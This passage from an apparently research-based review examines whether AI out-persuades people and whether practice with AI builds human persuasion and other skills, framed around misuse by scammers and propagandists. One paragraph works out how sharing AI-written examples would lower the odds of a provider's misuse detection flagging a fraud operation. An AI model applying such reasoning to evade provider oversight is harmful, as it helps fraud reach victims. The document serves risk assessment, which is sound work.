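gain per doubling = (13.9 − 8.7) / log₂(37 / 3.0) ≈ 1.4 pp

By this estimate, the coached debaters' 54% increase in claims should have added about 0.9 pp, and the measured gain was 1.0 pp. The coaching may therefore have worked just as the information account predicts, with an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

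The constrained AI fits the line less well. With 12 claims, it should have reached about 11.6 pp, but its tie with the coached debaters puts it near 9.7. The debaters matched it with less than half as many claims, so either they did something else well or extra facts count for less in short messages.

### What a person could learn from the AI

People can learn the parts of the AI's method that are a matter of choice, such as opening with evidence and answering an objection with a figure, and the debaters evidently did. The other part of the method is writing a lot, and eight hours of coaching barely changed how much the debaters wrote. Their messages averaged about 61 words after coaching, up from about 52, which closed about 4% of the gap with the AI's average of 294.

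Over a whole conversation, a coached debater wrote about 290 words and the full-speed AI about 1,900. To match the AI's 37 claims, the debater would have needed to make one every eight words, which is barely enough for a sentence. The constrained AI made about one claim every 27 words, and the coached debaters one every 62. A well-prepared person might get closer to the constrained AI's rate, but that AI only tied with the debaters, so there is little reason to expect a large benefit.

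People can often produce more than the experiment's chat window allowed. Hackenburg and colleagues banned pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed people who would otherwise use prepared answers. Outside an experiment, a person can keep a file of such answers, and fraud operations that mix people and AI already work from scripts. If a model wrote the file, a worker could send long, factual replies without learning to write them.

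The claims don't all have to be true, either. The count includes any statement that someone could check, whether or not it is correct, and accuracy varied widely between the AI models. A propagandist could skip the work of finding real evidence, which a debater with a reputation to protect has to do, but the experiments didn't test whether people who invent their facts persuade as well as people who research them.

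### Canvassers and the limits of text

The third experiment tested people who persuade for a living, because the debaters had trained for competitions. The 19 canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They shifted agreement by 6.9 percentage points, about the same as the laypeople who had come through the tournament. The AI shifted it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (interval 4.3 to 7.5).

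In the fourth experiment, the canvassers competed with AI on their own subject, charitable giving. Their firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a text conversation with one of 18 canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed the model to explain what a donation achieves.

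The AI raised 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers did, or nearly 15 pence more per person, and its effect was more than three times theirs. In an earlier version of the paper, the lead was 10.8 points, with the AI 17.2 points above the control group and the canvassers 6.4 points above it. The AI is clearly ahead in both versions, but the size of its lead is less certain.

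Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, calls such set-ups "quite contrived" and doubts that we can learn much about larger donations from people giving away fractions of a pound. Linch gives more weight to the modest effects of AI persuasion seen outside the lab so far, and places AI's overall ability between that of a median person and a median professional. If the AI's lead shrinks outside the lab, an organisation would have more reason to train people than the experiments suggest.

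The canvassers usually work at doors and on the phone, where people can speak much faster than they type. A listener can absorb only so much speech, so an AI with a voice would lose most of the advantage of writing 300 words at once. A spoken contest might therefore look more like the tie with the constrained AI, but this is a guess because all four experiments used text.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that face and voice may also help a human persuader, especially one the listener already knows and trusts. They also cite recent studies that found only small benefits from using video instead of text for political messages, and none from adding attentive listening to video conversations. The canvassers never used the coaching tool, so whether it would have helped them on a doorstep is untested.

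### Ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone from the four experiments to answer the questions again. The typical gap since the conversation was 10 months for the first two experiments, 5 months for the canvassers' policy conversations, and 4.5 months for the donation experiment. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 to keep or give away.

The changes in opinion had shrunk substantially, whether a person or an AI had produced them, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. The researchers hadn't preregistered this survey, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the main results. But the fading is unsurprising after one short conversation about a topic that participants hadn't chosen.

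How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's goal. A scammer needs the victim to stay convinced only until they send the money, and a canvasser who calls in the last week of a campaign needs the effect to last a few days. A propagandist who wants lasting change would have to keep returning to the same people. That favours cheap automation over trained staff, unless the staff can reach people a chatbot can't.

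The survey followed only the listeners' opinions. The researchers didn't test the debaters again, so nobody knows whether they still put more facts into their messages a few months after the coaching.

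## Trials in which practice with AI improved people's skills

In several randomised trials, people who practised with an AI model did better afterwards without its help. They wrote better cover letters, for example, and gave more comforting replies to someone in distress. These results look stronger than the coached debaters' uncertain gain, but the tests were also easier. Most took place within an hour of the practice, and none involved a live conversation with a real person.

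The trials cover four kinds of skill. Participants in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* comforted chatbots that played people in trouble. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained novice counsellors with a tool called CARE (*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*). Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) used a spoken version of CARE in a university course (*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*). Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) prepared people to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off (*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*). Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught people to write cover letters (*Coach not crutch*).

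| Skill | Participants | Groups compared | Test without the AI's help | Delay before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting someone | 968 US adults | No coaching; two short videos; AI coach; videos and AI coach | Chat with a new simulated person | Minutes |
| Counselling, one session | 94 novices | Simulated practice alone; simulated practice with AI feedback | Chat with a new simulated patient | Minutes |
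| Counselling, five-week course | 25 students | Four ways of reviewing a practice conversation | The student's next simulated patient | Until the student's next session |
| Negotiating | 267 people with US work experience | AI coach; ChatGPT; handbook | None, only a questionnaire | Minutes |
| Writing cover letters | 7,238 people in three experiments | AI tool; practice alone; no practice; human editors; Google Search; an AI-written example | A new cover letter | Minutes, and one day in two experiments |

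Only the writing experiments found a gain under all three of Trattner's conditions (no AI, new material and a delay), and their delay was just one day.

### An AI coach for comforting people

In the empathy trial, each participant had three four-minute text conversations with different chatbots, which played people who had, for example, lost a job or a parent. After each of the first two conversations, the AI coach gave participants in the coached groups about 120 words of comments and answered their questions. It gave no help during the conversations.

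An AI model then rated every conversation on three behaviours to encourage, such as asking the other person to say more, and three to avoid, such as giving unwanted advice. The overall score was the first total minus the second. The study reports gains in standard deviations (SD), which in simplified form means

gain = (average change with training − average change without) / SD

A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who rises by one SD from the average overtakes about a third of the group. Here, one SD was 2.9 points. The videos raised scores by 0.55 SD (1.6 points), the AI coach by 0.98 SD (2.8 points) and the two together by 1.26 SD (3.7 points).

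The videos lasted 92 seconds in total and featured a human communication coach with a large TikTok following. They produced more than half of the AI coach's gain and reduced unwanted advice just as much. The AI coach's advantage over a free video was therefore about 0.43 SD, less than half of its total gain. This advantage was clearest in getting people to ask questions.

The size of a gain in SD also depends on which SD the researchers use. The paper gives a larger one, 4.1 points, for responses before any coaching, and by that measure the AI coach's gain would be about 0.7 SD. People also differed widely in how much they improved. After allowing for the noise in individual scores, the researchers found reliable improvement in 22% of people with the AI coach, 9% with the videos and 3% with neither.

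GPT-4o both coached the participants and scored them, using the same list of behaviours for both, so they may have learned partly how to score well with GPT-4o. To check, the researchers asked 150 people to choose between pairs of conversations. The raters preferred the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time when the scores differed by 5 points, but only 51% of the time when they differed by 1. The paper estimates that an observer would prefer a typical coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but its fitted curve implies about 58%, only a little above the 50% expected by chance.

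The coaching didn't make participants write like an AI. They reused at least one three-word phrase from the coach's suggested wording, such as "tell me more", in about a quarter of conversations, but copied a whole suggested phrase in only about 1%. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 6% of sampled texts from coached participants and 14% from the control group. That difference may be due to chance, since the sample had only 50 conversations per group. Still, these results don't suggest that a messaging service could identify coached people by looking for AI-written text.

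Participants' ratings of their own empathy hardly predicted their scores. People may therefore be able to learn comforting language without feeling much empathy, which would be useful to a romance scammer. The trial didn't test this, however. Its participants had no reason to deceive anyone and had to keep up the tone for only four minutes, while a romance scam lasts weeks or months.

### Rehearsal with and without feedback

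Everyone in the empathy trial rehearsed with a simulated person, so the trial can't measure the effect of rehearsal. The CARE trial comes closer to measuring it, and its results suggest that rehearsal without feedback can teach bad habits.

The 94 novices each had less than a year of counselling experience. They read a five-minute tutorial, chatted with one simulated patient for ten minutes, practised on a second for 20 minutes and took a ten-minute test on a third. The researchers and experienced counsellors had designed the patients to be difficult. For example, the patients resisted suggestions and revealed little at first. During the practice, one group could read AI feedback that identified and explained the strengths and weaknesses of each reply and offered a better one where needed. The other group practised on the same patient without feedback.

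The researchers used small AI classifiers to label the replies the novices gave before and after the practice. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the share of replies.

| Type of reply | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15.0 |
| Strong reflection (restating what the patient has expressed) | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 |
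| Strong question | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 |
| Suggestion that needed improvement | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 |

Only the difference in empathy was statistically significant. It was large, at 0.72 SD, but about two-thirds of it came from a decline in the group without feedback, and the feedback group's own gain could have been chance. The feedback group improved significantly at reflections and questions, but not significantly more than the group without feedback, so the trial doesn't show that the feedback caused those gains.

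Louie, Shah and their colleagues attribute the decline to how the simulated patients behaved. The patients were sceptical of suggestions, and both groups learned to make fewer bad ones. But the patients reacted much the same whether or not a reply was empathetic, so novices without feedback had no reason to keep trying to be empathetic. Similarly, a simulated voter who responds well to every statistic would teach a canvasser to recite statistics. Training on a poor simulation could therefore leave an organisation's operatives less skilled than before.

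The novices didn't necessarily notice when their skills got worse. In the group without feedback, empathy declined, but confidence in skills such as listening and asking open questions rose by 0.36 points on an eight-point scale. Nearly half of this group reported using suggestions successfully in the test, compared with 14% of the group with feedback. People who had practised without feedback often still thought it was their job to solve the patient's problem.

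Both groups used AI, so the trial can't show whether CARE works better than role-play with a classmate. A classmate would also give the real human reaction that CARE's patients lacked.

In the longer classroom trial, 25 graduate students of psychotherapy completed 171 spoken practice sessions with simulated patients over five weeks. After each session, the software randomly assigned the student to review it with or without AI feedback, and to reflect on either the whole session or individual replies. Randomising every session lets researchers learn something from a small class, because each student tries several methods.

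The students gave the highest ratings to AI feedback combined with reflection on individual replies. They saw their own reply beside the AI's alternative and were asked to write a revised version. They rated the value of this activity at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for reflecting on the whole session without feedback. In 15 of 17 reflections on individual replies, they changed their original reply, and in 10 of those 15 they combined it with the AI's version instead of copying the AI's.

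The students' skills didn't improve in the session after this favourite activity, and their share of strong questions fell by 13 percentage points (95% interval from −25 to −1). Louie, Converse and their colleagues suggest that the students may have been trying techniques that the classifiers didn't measure. The drop could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested four skills against three alternative activities. Either way, the students' ratings were a poor guide to their performance in the next session. Every student practised with the tool, so the trial can't show whether five weeks of practice made them better counsellors.

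### Learning from a worked example

CARE's feedback included examples of better replies. Novices who saw more strongly empathetic examples during practice showed more empathy in the test, though the same wasn't true of questions or reflections. The researchers hadn't randomised how many good examples each person saw. Lira and colleagues randomised access to an example and found that seeing the example accounted for the whole benefit of practising with AI.

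In the first experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of good professional writing, such as using fewer words. One group then practised by improving a poor cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote text according to the principles. Another group improved the letter unaided, and a third skipped the practice. All three groups then rewrote a different letter without AI, in a window that blocked copying and pasting.

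The people who had practised with the AI tool scored 0.38 SD higher than those who had practised alone, which means that a randomly chosen person from the AI group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time. They also typed only about a quarter as much during the practice, which lasted around four minutes. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% expected those who practised alone to learn more.

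A day later, 87% of the participants took another test with a similar task. The AI group led by 0.41 SD, with no sign of fading. People who had practised alone and then received one AI-generated suggestion for improving their letter did no better than people who hadn't practised at all. A brief comment apparently helped much less than seeing a good version of the whole letter.

The last experiment, with 2,003 people, tested that explanation. One group only read a letter that the AI tool had rewritten. They scored 0.37 SD higher on the test than people who had practised alone, and did as well as those who had practised with the tool. The result was similar a day later among the 633 people who took the follow-up test. Reading the example took over two minutes less than practising with the AI.

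The coached debaters had such examples too, but after years of competing they had probably seen far more good arguments than most people have seen good cover letters.

Using worked examples instead of rehearsal could make misuse harder for a provider to detect. The invented firm with fifty recruits ran 500 practice sessions because every recruit rehearsed separately. If examples teach as much as rehearsal, one employee could produce them in ten sessions and share them with everyone. If each session independently has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag falls from 39% to about 1%. But scam compounds already have playbooks that are close to a collection of good examples, so the examples could add little.

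Examples may also teach conversation less well than they teach letter-writing. A finished letter shows all five principles, and a beginner can copy its layout and length. Lira and colleagues point out that an answer to a maths problem may not reveal the reasoning behind it. A transcript of a persuasive conversation probably falls between the two, because it shows what the persuader said but not why they chose it.

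### AI compared with human editors

One of the writing experiments, with 2,997 people, also offers a rare comparison between AI and expert human teachers. Everyone first improved a letter alone. The next day, they revised it with the AI tool, with comments and edits from a professional editor, or with tips and examples they found on Google. The 49 editors had an average of 25 years' experience. Everyone then wrote a new letter without help.

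People who had used the AI tool scored 0.20 SD higher on the final test than people who had worked with an editor's feedback, and 0.46 SD higher than people who had used Google. This is strong evidence of uplift over a web search, at least for an immediate test. The lead over editor feedback is less convincing because GPT-4o scored each letter on the same five principles that the AI tool followed when rewriting letters. An editor with decades of experience may have cared about other qualities in a letter.

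Human judges who chose which applicant to interview had no preference between the group taught by AI and the group taught by editors. Letters from each won 51% of their comparisons, while letters from the Google group won 47%. By this measure, which is closer to a real reader's decision, the AI taught about as well as the editors. A small group with no experienced colleague could use AI to get help of an editor's standard in seconds. The experiment included no later test, so it's unknown whether the effects of one kind of teaching last longer.

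### Feeling ready to negotiate

In the negotiation trial, a plain-text handbook did at least as well as the AI coach on most measures. The coach, Trucey, asked about the boss's personality, gave advice in stages and then played the boss in a rehearsal. Trucey and the handbook drew on the same published negotiation theory, while a third group used ChatGPT without it. The study took participants about 26 minutes on average, and they rated their own readiness before and after.

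| Change in self-rating | Trucey (134 people) | ChatGPT (66 people) | Handbook (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negotiating | −0.19 | +0.14 | −0.10 |
| Willingness to start a negotiation | +0.26 | +0.36 | +0.31 |
| Sense of empowerment | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.26 |

Trucey reduced fear the most, but its lead over the handbook was tiny and could easily be due to chance. Duddu and colleagues treat its lead over ChatGPT as statistically significant, although the test statistic they report (t = −1.8) falls short of the usual threshold for a two-sided test. The handbook had a clearer lead over Trucey in empowerment, which includes feeling competent and influential at work. Willingness to negotiate rose by similar amounts in all three groups.

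Interviews with 15 other people help to explain the handbook's success. They liked that they could skim all its advice at once and return to it later. Trucey's advice came in pieces, which some found tiring to put together, though its rehearsals helped people practise awkward conversations. Because Trucey combined advice with rehearsal, the trial can't show the effect of rehearsal alone.

Nobody in the trial took part in a negotiation, and the CARE novices showed that people can become more confident while becoming less skilled, so these ratings can't show which group would have got the raise. Less fear could still matter in itself. A new canvasser who is too nervous to knock on a door can't persuade anyone, and nervousness may also make a recruit to a fraud operation hesitate before the first call.

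### Real customers

Sales and customer service provide some evidence from conversations with real people. In *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (2021), Luo and colleagues ran field experiments that compared AI coaches with human managers. The AI's advantage was greatest for middle-ranking agents. The weakest agents struggled with the amount of feedback and did better when they were given less. The best agents were the most averse to coaching by an AI. Combining AI and human coaching worked better than using either alone.

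Those experiments came before ChatGPT. Two large studies have since examined live assistance. The first, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), covered 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. With an assistant that suggested replies, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and weaker agents gained the most. Agents with the assistant and two months on the job performed as well as agents without it who had worked there for more than six months.

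Such figures can't distinguish learning from reliance on the tool. But the assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes or hours, and the agents had to serve customers without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to check whether the agents had learned anything.

The agents finished their chats faster during outages than they had before they first got the assistant. This improvement was slight one month after adoption but clear after three months. Agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start became faster during outages, while agents who had mostly ignored them didn't.

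This is some of the best evidence that skill gained with a model transfers to real conversations, but it has several weaknesses. The estimates are noisy, and outages didn't happen at random, so the customers who wrote in during them may have had easier problems. Agents who chose to follow the suggestions may have differed from those who didn't. Agents also gained ordinary job experience during their three months with the assistant, and the result depends on how well the statistical analysis separates the two effects. The researchers could measure only the length of these chats, not their quality. The assistant had been working until shortly before each outage, so the study doesn't show how much skill would remain after weeks without it.

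If the finding is right, live assistance can gradually train the people who use it. The agents may have learned because each suggestion was a worked example that they could try out on a customer straight away. Their managers had reviewed only a few conversations a week and often just told them to be quicker. A ban after three months might therefore leave the invented fraud firm with workers who had already learned much of what the model had been telling them, whereas a ban on the first day would leave it with novices.

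In a newer trial on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), service agents received suggested diagnoses and solutions that they could use, change or ignore. Customer ratings rose most for the agents who had started with the lowest ratings. Ratings fell for the highest-rated agents, and their customers came back with the same problem more often. The trial didn't test for long-term learning or loss of skill, which the paper leaves to future research.

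In both studies the weakest workers gained the most, whereas Luo and colleagues' coach helped those in the middle most. This may be because a beginner can use a suggested sentence immediately but has to understand a page of feedback before it helps. An organisation with inexperienced recruits might therefore get more at first from live assistance than from coaching, though any lasting skill would be a side effect.

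### Practice tools for canvassers and union representatives

The tools closest to political persuasion have the least evidence behind them. One of them is Rep Coach, the practice tool for union representatives. TUC's *Augmenting union education with AI* describes how Campaign Lab and the consultancy Poteris developed it for PCS, a British union that mainly represents civil servants. They used the union's own training and organising materials so that the feedback would match its approach, and they revised the tool after user tests.

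The trials give that design some support. CARE's results suggest that feedback matters more than talking to a simulated person, and the writing experiments suggest that feedback should include good examples. But the union's materials describe what its organisers believe works, so a tool that teaches them accurately will also teach any mistakes they contain.

In their entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology, the makers mainly claim that representatives can feel more confident about starting organising conversations after practising on the AI. That may be true, and it may lead to more conversations, but it isn't evidence that more colleagues would join the union.

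No published trial appears to have tested whether Rep Coach, Campaign Lab's earlier doorknocking bot or the American tool canvasstraining.org makes people better at real conversations. A union could run one by giving half of its new representatives the AI tool and the other half the same number of hours of role-play with a colleague, then counting how many members each group recruits over the following months.

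## Trials in which help from AI built little or no skill

In several other trials, people did better while they had AI help, then no better or worse once they lost it. Most participants were solving maths problems, writing code or judging news stories, so the results are only indirect evidence about persuasion, but they do suggest which kinds of help a would-be operative could learn from. Laboratory trials of misuse risk add evidence about manual skill, which a chatbot can describe but can't demonstrate.

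### Fractions and reading after the AI disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In two of them, one group solved fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and participants had to solve three more problems alone. A comparison group did all the same problems without AI. The other experiment used the same design with reading comprehension questions.

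| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: comparison group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, original | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, revised | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these gaps are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the revised fractions experiment.

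The original fractions experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying from the AI. As a result, the comparison group lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group only 6 of its 191. In the revised version, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took first, without AI. The gap in the share of problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

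Participants earned the same whether or not their answers were right, so skipping a problem suggests they didn't want to try. A skipped problem also counts as unsolved, which explains part of the gap in scores. Of the problems they attempted in the revised experiment, the AI group solved about 79% and the comparison group about 83%. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a run of instant answers, ordinary effort feels slow. If so, live assistance could be poor preparation for work like canvassing or cold calling, in which many strangers say no. But people who do such work for money or a cause have reasons to persist that these participants lacked.

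The way people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the revised experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, and those who ignored the AI solved 89%. But people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in ability or motivation. They had similar scores on the opening test, but its three easy questions can't rule out such differences.

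In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) came closer to controlling such habits by varying the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse after the AI was gone. People who find puzzles hard would both ask more and score lower, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate each person's starting ability from their later change. Those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

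The AI groups may have missed practice without losing any skill. Liu and colleagues' comparison group had just solved a series of similar problems unaided, and everyone saw the correct solution after a mistake. None of the three experiments had a group that did nothing beforehand, which Trattner's design would need to distinguish missed practice from lost skill. The experiments also ended within about 15 minutes, so they can't show whether the gap would last until the next day.

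### A month of judging news with a chatbot

A longer study found no sign that repeated AI help taught people to recognise fake news. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. At each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot, which searched the web for evidence and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone.

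Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points after the discussions. The researchers had removed the items that their AI system got wrong, so participants who deferred to it were nearly always right. Unaided accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items.

Accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of retention, because participants had not talked to the chatbot for two weeks. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, with a 95% interval from −15.3 to +1.7, so the drop may be due to chance. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the steeper fall at the end of sessions could reflect tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on the chatbot.

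The study had no group without AI. Participants might have become bored and careless over the month anyway, or the later items might have been harder, so the study is better evidence that people didn't improve than that the chatbot damaged their judgement. Even so, 18 of the 67 participants started out sceptical and came to credit the AI with teaching them.

The researchers had built the chatbot to persuade, which may be why people learned so little from it. In an exploratory analysis, participants whose chatbot asked more guiding questions tended to be slightly less accurate on fake items during the conversation and more accurate on new ones afterwards. The questions may have made people do some of the thinking themselves. But the researchers compared 21 conversational strategies, and the correlation with later accuracy (r = 0.29, p = 0.047) is weak enough to be a coincidence.

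### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 mostly junior software engineers who already had most of the skills they needed. They used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half could consult an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

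The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The difference was large (0.74 SD) and was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time the assistant saved.

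In its published account of the trial, Anthropic suggests that the engineers without AI learned by running into more errors and having to fix them. A persuader makes comparable mistakes, such as using an opening line that puts a stranger off. If a model writes all the lines, the recruit may never find out which of their own would have failed.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 AI users by how they worked. Twelve relied on the assistant to write or repair their code and averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other twelve asked it for explanations or asked it only conceptual questions, and they averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers labelled habits as good or bad partly by quiz scores, which guarantees a gap. Also, only two people had the highest-scoring habit (86%). They let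 the AI write their code, as the lowest scorers did, but then questioned it until they understood the result.

Another experiment, described in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), is more relevant to uplift because it compared AI with ordinary online resources. Wiles and colleagues gave management consultants data-science tasks. Consultants with GPT-4 did better on the tasks, but later, without it, they knew no more than those who had used the online resources.

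### A plain chatbot and a tutor in school mathematics

The best evidence on how the design of an AI tool affects learning comes from a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised and then took an exam without any aids. The exam questions closely resembled the practice problems.

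The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with books and notes, a plain GPT-4 chatbot or a GPT-4 tutor. They instructed the plain chatbot to help with the problem and follow the student's requests, and it usually gave away the solution. They instructed the tutor to ask what the student had tried and give hints in small steps. Its instructions also included the correct solution, common mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to those mistakes.

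| Practice method | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with books and notes, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The published standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 30% for the exam loss, so some harm is likely but its size is uncertain. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged, with an interval from about 9% worse to 7% better. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that the tutor prevented most of the harm but did not improve unaided performance.

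Bastani and colleagues conclude that most students with the plain chatbot simply copied its answers. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time, so it could have harmed learning by teaching faulty methods. To check this, the researchers matched each exam question to its practice problem. Faulty reasoning from the chatbot lowered scores on the practice problem but had no detectable effect on the matching exam question, where it should have misled students again if they had studied it. Students most often asked the plain chatbot for the answer, whereas those with the tutor increasingly attempted the problems and asked for help.

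The students misjudged what they had learned, much as the novice counsellors had. Those who used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who used the tutor overestimated how well they had done.

### When an answer can teach

These trials suggest that people miss out on practice when a model supplies the answers, but get it when the model sets tasks and comments on their attempts. That would explain why novice counsellors improved with CARE's feedback on their replies. It would also mean that someone who asks a chatbot for finished scam messages learns less than someone who writes the messages and asks for criticism.

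The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Bastani and colleagues randomised the kind of AI help, which gives much stronger evidence than the other trials' data on habits people chose for themselves. But their tutor also had the correct solutions and the teachers' advice, so they can't be sure it was the hints that protected the exam scores. In a similar comparison, *AI Cosmos* (2026) found that a learning environment built around realistic scenarios produced larger immediate gains than a plain assistant, by 0.56 SD (95% interval 0.10 to 1.05). Its lead over an AI acting as a teacher was 0.34 SD, with an interval that included zero.

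AI tutoring can also improve learning. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* summarises a physics experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which undergraduates learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes. The experiment covered only a short period of teaching and measured learning immediately afterwards.

In other trials, people learned a good deal from complete answers, which contradicts the simple version of the explanation. Lira and colleagues' participants learned to write cover letters by reading ones that an AI had rewritten. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on maths problems. Those who received worked solutions from ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help.

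The difference may depend on whether the answer shows every step, as a worked solution does, or only a result such as "7/12". People also have to read the answer with some attention. Bastani and colleagues' chatbot often explained its solutions, but its users mostly wanted the result.

The maths trials may underestimate what persuaders can learn from a model's suggestions, because a suggested line in a sales or scam chat is more like the rewritten letter than an answer such as "7/12". The trials are a better guide to how much workers learn when they paste in replies without reading them.

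If people learn more from tutoring than from being given answers, some measures to protect students could also help people who train for harmful work. Anthropic's account of the programming trial mentions ChatGPT's Study Mode and the learning modes in Claude Code, which are meant to build understanding. A general-purpose mode that withholds finished text and asks users to try first would make it harder to get a ready-made message, but it would also coach a patient user better.

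Few of these trials tested people after a delay. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. The researchers didn't control who used AI, so they compared problems and settings in which AI was easier or harder to use. If those comparisons are fair, the result suggests that the losses extend beyond short experiments.

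### Hands-on skill in the laboratory

Some skills are hard to learn from text, however good the explanation, because they depend on tacit knowledge. This is know-how that people can't easily put into words, such as how firmly to hold a tool or when a sample looks wrong. Face-to-face persuasion involves some too, such as judging from someone's expression when to stop talking. The best evidence on whether AI helps novices with such skills comes from biology, where researchers worry that chatbots could help people do dangerous work.

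*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, run by the research group Active Site. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on practical tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. Half had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The others had the internet without AI. Participants received no instruction in the tasks and could try each one as often as they liked.

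Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without it (6.6%). With so few successes, this comparison is almost uninformative. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

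Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. For a task that 20% of people complete with the internet alone, the estimate implies that 28% would complete it with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. AI may therefore have been useless or quite helpful, but it probably didn't triple the chance of success.

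Measures of partial progress favoured AI more consistently. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group had got that far. In one basic task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. AI seemed to help people start and make progress more than it helped them finish.

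Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn manual technique better by watching a demonstration than by reading about it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed in the basic task.

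But a lack of hands-on experience wasn't always the obstacle. More than half of the internet group succeeded in the basic task, which experts had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. In another task, participants struggled to choose the right materials, and the models frequently gave them wrong information. Better models could correct that kind of error without teaching anyone manual technique.

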